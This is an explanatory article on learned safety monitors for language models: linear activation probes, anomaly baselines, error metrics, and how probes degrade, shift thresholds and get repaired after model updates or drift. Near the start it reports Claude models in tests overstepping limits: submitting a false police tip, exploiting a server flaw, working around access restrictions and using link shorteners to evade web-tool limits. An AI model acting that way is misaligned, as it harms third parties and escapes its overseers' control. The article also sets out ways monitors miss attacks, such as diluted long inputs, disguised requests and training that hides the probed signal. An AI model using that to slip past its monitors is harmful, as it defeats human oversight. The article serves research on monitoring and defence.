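# Learned anomaly monitors that adapt alongside the AI systems they monitor

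## What is a learned monitor, and why would it have to change?

A learned monitor is a detector that watches an AI system in use and raises an alarm when the system's inputs, internal computations or actions look harmful. "Learned" means that developers fit the detector to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, build such monitors to catch, for instance, requests for weapons instructions or agents that take actions on the internet that nobody asked for. The models change often and people keep finding new uses for them, so a monitor that works well now may work badly a few months later. Developers then update it, but an update can make the monitor start accepting harmful behaviour or flagging harmless behaviour.

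### Why watch a system while it runs

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account of an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and then carried them out. The tip ended up as spam and went no further. Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

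Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that, sorts this and similar cases into four kinds. Claude models had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), a review that began in July uncovered most of the cases in stored transcripts.

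A run-time monitor has to score an action early enough for a person or program to stop it, whereas a review of transcripts finds harm after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such monitor, a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the agent's command to outside software before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The Philadelphia case probably falls outside that description, because the test gave the model internet access on purpose. The written instructions would not have helped much either. A news article, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), quotes the company's admission that they "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic has since built tooling that it says blocks every case in the October report. Rijo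 writes that the company has also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tooling works reliably.

Monitors also have to handle a large volume of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) searched roughly 481 million. A lightweight first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for a full reading. Even this retrospective review needed a lightweight filter before the more compute-intensive reading. Much of the interest in probes comes from the same need.

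### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors, called activations, contain a good deal of information about what the text means. This information often takes a simple form, in which texts that share a property, such as asking for something dangerous, have activations shifted in roughly the same direction.

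A probe is a small classifier that reads such a property from the activations. The commonest kind is linear, and its whole calculation is

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single learned number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the results. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the developer has set the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, at 1, this case triggers one. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

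To train the probe, a developer collects texts labeled, for example, as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, then adjusts w and b until harmful texts score high and harmless ones score low. This doesn't change the model. The model already computes h when it answers, so using the probe adds one dot product per token.

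The developer needs one verdict for a whole conversation, so the monitor has to combine the scores from its many tokens. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* describes work at Anthropic in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first tried averaging the activations over the whole text. This did badly on long inputs, where averaging dilutes the signal from a few dangerous sentences. Their better version scores each token separately, keeps a running average of the scores in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest value that average reaches.

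Researchers first used probes to study what a network represents and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, traces the method to a diagnostic technique from 2016. Researchers later turned to monitoring, and a common example is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference. They had GPT-4o write a training set of high-stakes messages, where an error could do serious harm, and low-stakes messages, where it could not. They fitted probes to layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and tested them on quite different material, including medical dialogues and transcripts of tool use.

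Failures found by hand show how rough the learned direction can be. A message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit scored as high-stakes until the word "emergency" was deleted. A request for "responsible money laundering" could go undetected.

### Monitors that learn what is normal

Unlike a probe of this kind, an anomaly detector doesn't need labelled examples of the fault. The developer gives it a large sample of ordinary behaviour, and it learns a baseline, which is a description of what is normal. It then flags whatever departs far enough from that baseline. The behaviour might be the sequence of tools an agent calls, the files it opens or, as with the probe, its activations. In the simplest version, the baseline is the average vector of the normal cases and how much each entry usually varies. The anomaly score is the distance of a new case from that average, measured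 in units of the usual variation.

The two designs fail differently. A classifier trained on labelled faults is good at recognising similar faults but may give a low score to one unlike anything in its training set, such as an invented police tip, which nobody would think to include. An anomaly detector has some chance of catching the tip, since agents running tests rarely write to homicide detectives. But it detects unusual behaviour, whether or not it is harmful, so it will also flag a harmless new tool on the first day anyone uses it and miss harmful behaviour that looks routine. If harmful behaviour was common in the "ordinary" data used to set the detector's baseline, the baseline will include it.

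### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and makes errors at the rates McKenzie and colleagues measured for their best probe at a strict threshold, treating their high-stakes cases as the harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, here 43 out of 100, or 43%. Of the 142 alarms, 99 are false. If harm were rarer, say 100 cases in a million, the same monitor would raise 9,999 false alarms for its 43 correct ones, so even a low false positive rate can produce more alarms than a review team can handle.

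Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a pair of rates describes the monitor at only one threshold. The AUC describes it across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUC is then 7/9, or about 0.78. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

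A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUC above 0.91 on the test data, but the best probe missed more than half the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best monitor they built from a full language model caught only 55% at that rate. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language-model monitors should be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user.

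The AUC also doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set thresholds from samples of harmless cases, with a statistical safety margin, and then checked them on new data. On AgentDojo, a test suite for tool-using agents, a threshold based on 100 harmless cases should have kept false positives under 10%, but the actual rate was 18.7%. Another test set had only 23 harmless cases available, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

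### What probes cost

Given error rates like these, the argument for probes is mostly that they use little compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy, assuming that the activations require no extra compute because the model is running anyway. That assumption seems fair. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* timed the copying of one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model and found no measurable slowdown for a single request and a 0.067% slowdown for a batch of eight.

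The Anthropic figures are less dramatic but closer to a commercial setting. Using one Claude model as a safety filter for a larger one added about 25% to the cost of running the larger one. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.1% as an illustrative cost for a probe, because the real figure depends on confidential details of the model. At that cost, their better probes detected requests for bioweapons instructions about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

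Both groups recommend using the probe as a first filter. In the Anthropic design, the total cost is the cost of the probe plus f times the cost of the expensive classifier, where f is the share of harmless cases that the probe sends on. If f is 5% and the expensive classifier costs as much to run as the guarded model, monitoring costs 0.1% for the probe plus 5% for the classifier, or 5.1% of the cost of running the model. In their tests, this kind of pipeline cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, nobody had yet deliberately attacked these probes, and they point out that an attack that fools the probe never reaches the expensive classifier.

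### What changes, and what a developer can do about it

A probe's weights fit one model's activations at one time. Three things can move afterwards, and it helps to keep them apart.

The model can change. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the October cases partly by modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Such retraining also alters the model's activations, which can make the probes that read them less accurate. This loss of accuracy in an unchanged monitor is called staleness, and researchers have measured it directly.

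The way a model is used can change even when the model doesn't. Customers may connect an agent to a payment system, or attackers may find new ways to disguise old requests. Statisticians call this concept drift, a change over time in the data a detector receives or in the relation between the data and the correct label. The correct label changes, for example, if opening a company's payroll file might be a sign of theft in March but is part of an agent's assigned job by June.

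And the monitor can change, because its developers change it. They have roughly six options.

| Way of handling the monitor | What changes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Left fixed | Nothing | The original training set |
| New threshold | Only the alarm level | A sample of cases known to be harmless |
| Realigned to the new model | The translation of new activations into a form the old probe can use | The original training set |
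| Retrained on fixed labels | w and b | The original texts, run through the new model |
| Retrained on recent traffic | w and b, or the baseline | People or a separate model; an anomaly detector may simply assume that most traffic is normal |
| Retrained on its own verdicts | w and b, or the baseline | The monitor's earlier decisions |

Setting a new threshold is the easiest repair, but it doesn't change how the monitor ranks cases. If harmful cases no longer score above harmless ones, no threshold will separate them.

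Realignment keeps the probe and translates the activations it receives. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) expresses activations relative to a set of anchor examples, so that a probe trained on one model can score another. Once the activations are available, the translation is a single matrix multiplication.

Retraining on fixed labels needs more computation, but often not much data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 examples to 80. Probes that detect high-stakes situations and harmful replies lost a few hundredths of AUC, while probes for instruction-following lost up to 0.21. For some properties, a developer could therefore refit a probe after every model update with very few resources. However, the training texts would still reflect how the system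 was used when they were collected.

Retraining on recent traffic fixes that. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the best language-model monitor. But labels are hard to get when traffic runs to millions of cases. The easiest source is the monitor itself, which can be retrained on the cases it flagged as harmful and those it passed as harmless. This is a self-labelled update, and it adds no outside information about which verdicts were wrong.

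The last two rows of the table are hard to tell apart in practice. Before refitting an anomaly detector on last month's traffic, a developer will naturally remove the cases that raised alarms. The new baseline then depends on the old detector's verdicts, and anything harmful that it missed is treated as normal. Detectors with a rolling baseline, which refit themselves on a moving window of recent behaviour, can do this without anyone deciding that they should.

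### Two directions of drift

A monitor has false tolerance when it has learned to treat harmful behaviour as normal. False-alarm drift occurs when a monitor flags a growing share of harmless cases over successive updates. The immune system can fail in similar ways, by tolerating a tumour or attacking the body's own tissue.

For a single kind of case, moving a monitor's threshold roughly trades false tolerance against false-alarm drift, but a monitor that handles many kinds of case can have both problems at once. Imagine one that watches a coding agent and, before an update, flags 45 of 50 attempts to copy passwords, 45 of 50 attempts to delete security logs, and 1% of harmless tasks. After the update, it flags 48 of the password attempts but only 10 of the log deletions, because deletions it had missed had been included in the training data as harmless. The agent has also gained a new payment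 tool, and the monitor flags 15% of legitimate uses of that tool. Raising the threshold to reduce the payment alarms would let through even more log deletions, and lowering it to catch the deletions would add to the payment alarms.

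## What happens to a fixed probe when its model is updated?

A probe is tied to one model because different models can hold the same information in quite different arrangements. Entry 1,200 of an activation vector, for example, has no meaning that all models share. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm, reports an extreme case in which ordinary linear probes were moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes performed at chance level, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same vector length. Updating a model changes it far less than replacing it with a different one, so a probe may still work after an update. Whether it does depends heavily on the kind of update.

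### How often probes go stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and scored the same test prompts again. The four kinds of probe were for harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The last kind separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a computer process.

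Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it uses less memory. The other seven involved fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank of 16 that Duan used, B and A together have about 131,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. Duan trained one such adapter for general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal data from text, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into W. The seventh update used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

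The design had 2,880 cells, with six layers and five training samples for every combination. Only 2,520 ran, because the rest needed quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published. Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe's AUC was at least 0.75 before the update. A big drop meant a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure meant an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

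Quantization did little harm. Of its 840 cells, 1.9% had a big drop and none failed operationally. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of cells had a big drop, and after QLoRA 54% did. About 14% of the fine-tuned cells failed operationally. The median loss of AUC under LoRA was only 0.037, so some probes lost a great deal while many lost little. Separate and merged adapters broke almost the same cells, which suggests the changed weights caused the damage, rather than the way the software applies them. The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because Duan tested QLoRA only with the safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters.

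The probes also differed widely from one another.

| Probe | Median AUC before update | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57% | 28% | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
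| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | 8% | 0% | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because they cover all twelve updates. Only 16 of the 768 big drops came from quantization, so more than 80% of the privacy probes had a big drop after fine-tuning, compared with at most 12% of the refusal-compliance probes. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, surface-level property, which a model may store in directions that training easily disturbs. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also directly retrained how the model handles personal data. The privacy probes also started at 0.85, so a smaller drop was enough to make them fail.

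The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most around 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows only one false alarm.

The refusal-compliance probes' good results may not generalize either. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on the same collection of prompts, XSTest, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse unsafe requests. The AUC of their ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.08 after only 256 or 512 training examples. The two experiments used different fine-tuning data, which may be enough to make an otherwise stable probe degrade.

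### The signal moves

A drop in AUC could mean that the update destroyed the information the probe relied on, or that the information now lies in a different direction. Suppose activations have two entries. Harmless prompts scatter around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with w = (1, 0) has an AUC of 0.98. Suppose fine-tuning then rotates all the activations by 60 degrees around (0, 0), so that the harmful prompts centre on (1.5, 2.6). The old probe still measures only the first entry, where the gap has shrunk from 3 to 1.5, so its AUC falls to 0.86. A new probe pointing towards (1.5, 2.6) has an AUC of 0.98 because the centres of the two groups are still 3 apart.

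Duan ran the equivalent test on real activations. In 42 cells, new probes trained on the updated model regained a median 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. So the updated model usually still separates harmful from harmless text, but the frozen probe's weights no longer point in the right direction. Repeating the safety fine-tuning with three random seeds changed the median AUC loss by no more than 0.024, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the result. In a check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's replies lost 0.08 AUC, compared with 0.03 for probes that read prompts.

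What moves the signal is less clear. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, offer one account. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction, and many match concepts that people recognise, such as Python programming. Their dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. If feature j has strength z_j and direction d_j, a linear probe's score is roughly

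w·h + b ≈ Σ z_j (w·d_j) + b

The probe in effect gives each feature a fixed weight, w·d_j. If training changes which features activate for a given prompt, the score changes, even if the dictionary and the probe stay the same.

Galichin and colleagues compared six base models, which have learned only to continue text, with their chat versions. Dictionaries learned on the base models still described the chat models well. The share of variation they failed to explain rose by 7 to 8%, mostly because of the switch to chat text, with only 2 to 3% due to the change of model. On 13 to 17% of tokens, the two models' activations pointed in clearly different directions. On those tokens, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. So the chat models mostly used the same features as the base models, but on different tokens.

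They examined refusal most closely, in Gemma-2-2B. For the base model and the chat model separately, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%.

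This fits Duan's results but doesn't establish the cause. Turning a base model into a chat model is a much bigger change than adding a LoRA adapter, and Duan did not examine which internal directions moved. The 64 features also only partly reproduced the model's refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. Galichin and colleagues cite other research that found features specific to fine-tuned models, including some for tool use and apologies. If some features are new, a probe trained on the old model has no sensible weight for them.

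### What AUC leaves out

Duan's criteria for a stale probe use AUC, which measures only ranking. The recall figures depend on ranking too, because they assume a threshold that gives the stated false positive rate on the updated model. But a probe in use has a threshold set before the update, and the update can shift every score relative to that threshold without changing the ranking.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. Now suppose an update adds the same amount to every score.

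| Change in every score | False positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the differences between harmful and harmless scores. But the shift can increase either false alarms or misses, even though the probe itself hasn't changed. In 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, the probe raises about 98 false alarms and misses 25 harmful cases before the shift. After a shift of −1, it raises four false alarms and misses 63 harmful cases. After a shift of +1, it raises about 900 false alarms and misses five harmful cases.

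Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both errors in real updates. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied probe and threshold unchanged to the next version of the model. They tested 16 updates of public models and repeated two of them on a second set of prompts, which gave 18 cases. When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-trained version, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 nearly matches the −1 row of the table: recall fell from 74% to 37%, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

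None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine cases in which most of the updates turned a base model into an instruction-trained one. The other nine cases were mostly updates to models that already had instruction training. In that group, two rates at least doubled, one fell by more than half, and six stayed within a factor of two. Chatbot companies usually make this second kind of update, so their probes' false positive rates may change less. But the two groups also differed in how prompts were given to the models, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the difference.

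Safety training was especially likely to cause false alarms. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false positive rate was 1.6 times its target after general training and 21 times its target after safety training. Both kinds of training moved the activations almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but safety training also moved those of harmless prompts slightly towards the harmful side, which was enough to cause false alarms at a strict threshold. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous can be affected most. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts before the instruction-training update to Mistral and 48% after it.

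Shire and Kim saw little loss of AUC, while Duan saw big drops in nearly half the fine-tuned cells. Better probes probably explain part of the difference. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts, averaged activations over tokens, tuned the fitting procedure and kept the best layer. Duan trained on at most about 600 prompts, used only the last token and covered six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim found losses of up to 0.11, and up to 0.16 with the default fitting settings. They also had no privacy probes, which account for almost half of Duan's big drops. Careful design therefore seems to protect the ranking much more than the threshold.

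### Long inputs and two opposite failures

A probe's scores can also shift because the inputs change while the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, János Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on very long prompts made up mostly of program code. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones contained an attack request around or between the code files.

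A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.1% of the long attacks and flagged only 0.5% of the harmless long prompts. A version of the MultiMax design with 20 scoring heads missed none of the attacks but flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts.

Averaging diluted the signal, as Cunningham and colleagues had found at Anthropic. MultiMax avoids this by adding up the highest token score from each head. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of tokens. Among 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest is about 3.2 on average, and among a million draws it is about 4.9. Token scores are not independent, but their maximum probably rose in a similar way here. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds using data with no long prompts, so the thresholds did not correct for either effect.

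Which of these probes is worse depends on what errors cost. The team chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates,

Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

where e_i is the error rate on one test set and w_i its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. With these weights, the averaging probe had an overall test error of 6.2% and the 20-head MultiMax probe one of 38.1%. A probe that missed almost every long attack therefore came out about six times better. The team's reasoning is that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never trigger an alarm. That makes sense for a product with a huge number of users, but thresholds chosen this way will lean towards letting attacks through.

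Changing the probe's design removed most of the problem. The probe the team selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. With no long prompts in its training data, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A different probe, trained directly on long prompts, missed 1.3% and flagged 1.2%, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

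### Finding the probes that need repair

Rechecking every probe after every update takes time and labelled data, so Duan tried to predict which ones would degrade. The predictor used facts available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC, and the distance between the harmful and harmless activations. Duan left a whole family of updates out of training, then had the predictor rank the probes' performance losses in that family. The rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model left out of training, the advantage was much smaller, 0.67 against 0.64, and fell short of the margin Duan had set in advance. This isn't surprising, since the study had only two models. A developer with time to recheck 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of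 the big losses by using the predictor than by using simpler ways of choosing.

The predictor estimates changes in AUC, so it would not warn of a shifted threshold. Shire and Kim propose a check for that, which needs only the harmless prompts that set the threshold in the first place. The developer runs them through the new model and compares the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before and after the update. If scores are roughly normal, the false positive rate should change by a factor of

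G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. In the shifted-score example, G is about 9 for the shift of +1 and 0.04 for the shift of −1. Shire and Kim raise a flag when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across the layers of their first group of models, this caught 92% of the cases in which the real rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%. Simply counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

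A low G deserves as much attention as a high one. In the Mistral case, the probe lost half its detections as false alarms fell, so a developer watching only false alarms could mistake the change for an improvement. To measure the lost detections directly, the developer also needs labeled harmful prompts.

### Setting a new threshold

If an update has only shifted the level of the scores, the developer just needs to reset the threshold. To do this, the developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score at or above it. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the false positive rate came back to within 2% of its target. For the Mistral update that had raised the false positive rate to 15%, recall was 35% after the reset, down from 40% before the update. Recall fell because the probe ranked prompts slightly less accurately,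 which changing the threshold can't fix.

This repair assumes that the stored prompts still resemble what harmless users send. If users of a coding assistant start pasting in whole code libraries, a threshold based on short questions will be wrong for them. A set of 1,000 prompts is also fairly small, because the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores.

Recent traffic would be more up to date, but it is unlabelled. Shire and Kim tried setting the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of this traffic as before. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

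### Translating the activations

Realignment tries to undo the movement itself. The developer takes prompts without labels and runs each one through both the old model and the new one, which gives pairs of activations, h_old and h_new. A fitting procedure then finds a matrix A that brings A·h_new as close as possible to h_old on average. From then on the monitor computes

score = w·(A·h_new) + b

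with w and b unchanged. In the two-entry example above, A would turn every point back by 60 degrees.

Duan tested this on 216 cells. Of these, 105 didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the actual results were much better than it required. Privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Probes for harmful requests ended slightly above where they had started. Performance got much worse when Duan used a random rotation for A or paired activations from different prompts, so the gain comes from the correct pairing.

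A realigned probe may still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix A in 27 cases. Ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large entries, preserved the AUC in all 27 but left the false positive rate off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 each time. A stricter method that allows only rotations and reflections missed the target in 13. A matrix that is accurate on average can still misplace the few highest scores on harmless inputs, which determine the false positive rate.

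The method needs a working copy of the old model and a change that a matrix can undo. It also assumes that the old model's representations are the ones worth restoring, because a perfect A would give every prompt the score it would have received under the old model. If the old model represented a disguised request for a nerve agent as a chemistry question, and the new one has learned to recognise it, realignment could turn the new model's correct activation back into one that the old probe scores as harmless. Conversely, if fine-tuning has merged two concepts that the old model kept apart, no matrix can separate them again. Unlabelled pairs won't reveal either problem. Duan's adapters were small and seem not to have caused either, but a major new version of a model might well do so.

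### Retraining on the old labels

Refitting w and b on the original labelled texts requires no assumption about how the activations moved. Duan's 98% recovery comes from this procedure. The refitted probe can also pick up distinctions that the old model didn't make. It needs a new threshold, and the developer has to keep some labelled cases out of the fit to test it.

The labels must still be true, however. A prompt labelled as a request for a bomb recipe keeps that label whichever model receives it, but some probes detect the model's own behaviour. In one task that Bakker and Louizos used, each model wrote its own replies to a set of prompts, a separate safety model labelled those replies as safe or unsafe, and the probe learned to predict the label. After an update, the model will answer some of those prompts differently and may refuse one that used to produce an unsafe reply, so the developer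 has to collect and label new replies. Retraining is harder still if the update rewarded the model for a low probe score, because such training can move the signal to where a probe no longer finds it.

### Probes that measure distances

Bakker and Louizos take a different approach and build the probe so that it depends less on any one model's coordinates. They choose a fixed set of anchors, 300 or 600 example prompts in most of their experiments, and store the model's activations for them. For each new case they compute the angle between its activation u and each anchor's activation v,

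angle = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

For example, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 45 degrees. The probe's input is the list of angles, one per anchor, so it has the same length for every model. The "local" version uses activations from one layer, while the "global" version first joins the activations from many layers into one long vector.

To test whether probes go stale, Bakker and Louizos trained them on XSTest for two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned the models to refuse unsafe requests. Across eight combinations of model, method and amount of training data, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUC, while global anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. Local anchored probes beat ordinary ones on the smaller model but did worse than them on the larger one, losing up to 13 points.

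Rotating the whole space preserves the angles between activations and anchors only if the anchors rotate too. In the main tests, the anchors' activations came from the old model, so this geometry doesn't explain the global version's success. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed them with the updated model, the local probes often improved, while the global ones stayed about the same or got worse. Some of the advantage over the ordinary probes, which used one layer each, may come from using six layers, because fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb all six equally.

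Anchored probes assume that the updated model still arranges examples in a similar way relative to the anchors. This assumption can fail even when the model retains the information the probe needs. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, partway through a model's work on a mathematics problem, whether its answer would be correct. When they transferred the probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79, so the information was present but arranged differently. Transfer can also reduce recall at a strict threshold more than it reduces AUC. On one safety task, moving a probe to another model lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.89, but recall at a 10% false positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76%.

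### Small models and modest updates

The models in these update experiments had between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and much of the fine-tuning used small adapters. Duan says that two models can't show how general the pattern is, and one of the four monitors used artificial high-stakes examples that are cleaner than real conversations. The Gemini study involved a large commercial model but changed the inputs rather than the model.

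A company that releases a new flagship model may change the training data, run reinforcement learning for a long time and alter the architecture. It isn't obvious whether such changes would degrade probes more or less on a much larger model. Sometimes the old probe can't be used on the new model at all. Shire and Kim had to leave the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 out of their tests because the activation vector changed length, so the old probe's weights no longer fit.

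## How does a monitor decide when to update its picture of normal?

A developer who releases a new version of a model can recheck every probe that day. But changes in how people use the model aren't scheduled, so the person who runs the monitor needs a rule for when to refit it.

Researchers on concept drift distinguish blind updating from informed updating. Blind updating refits a detector on a schedule, or adjusts it slightly after every case, whether or not anything has changed. Informed updating changes the detector only when a statistical test detects a change. Gama, Medas and colleagues drew this distinction in *Learning with Drift Detection* in 2004 and described the main difficulty with the blind approach. A detector refitted on a short window of recent data adapts quickly but can perform worse when nothing is changing, while one that uses a long window is stable but slow to react.

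### Updating after every case

The commonest blind rule is the rolling average,

b′ = b + a(x − b)

where b is the old baseline, x is the newest measurement, b′ is the new baseline, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the baseline moves. Suppose an agent normally makes 10 tool calls per task and then starts getting tasks that need 20. With a = 0.25, the baseline rises to 12.5 after one task, 14.4 after two and 19 after eight. With a = 0.02, it takes 114 tasks to reach 19. The monitor raises an alarm when x is far from b, so a also determines how long the new behaviour keeps causing alarms. A change slow enough to stay within the alarm limits simply takes the baseline with it.

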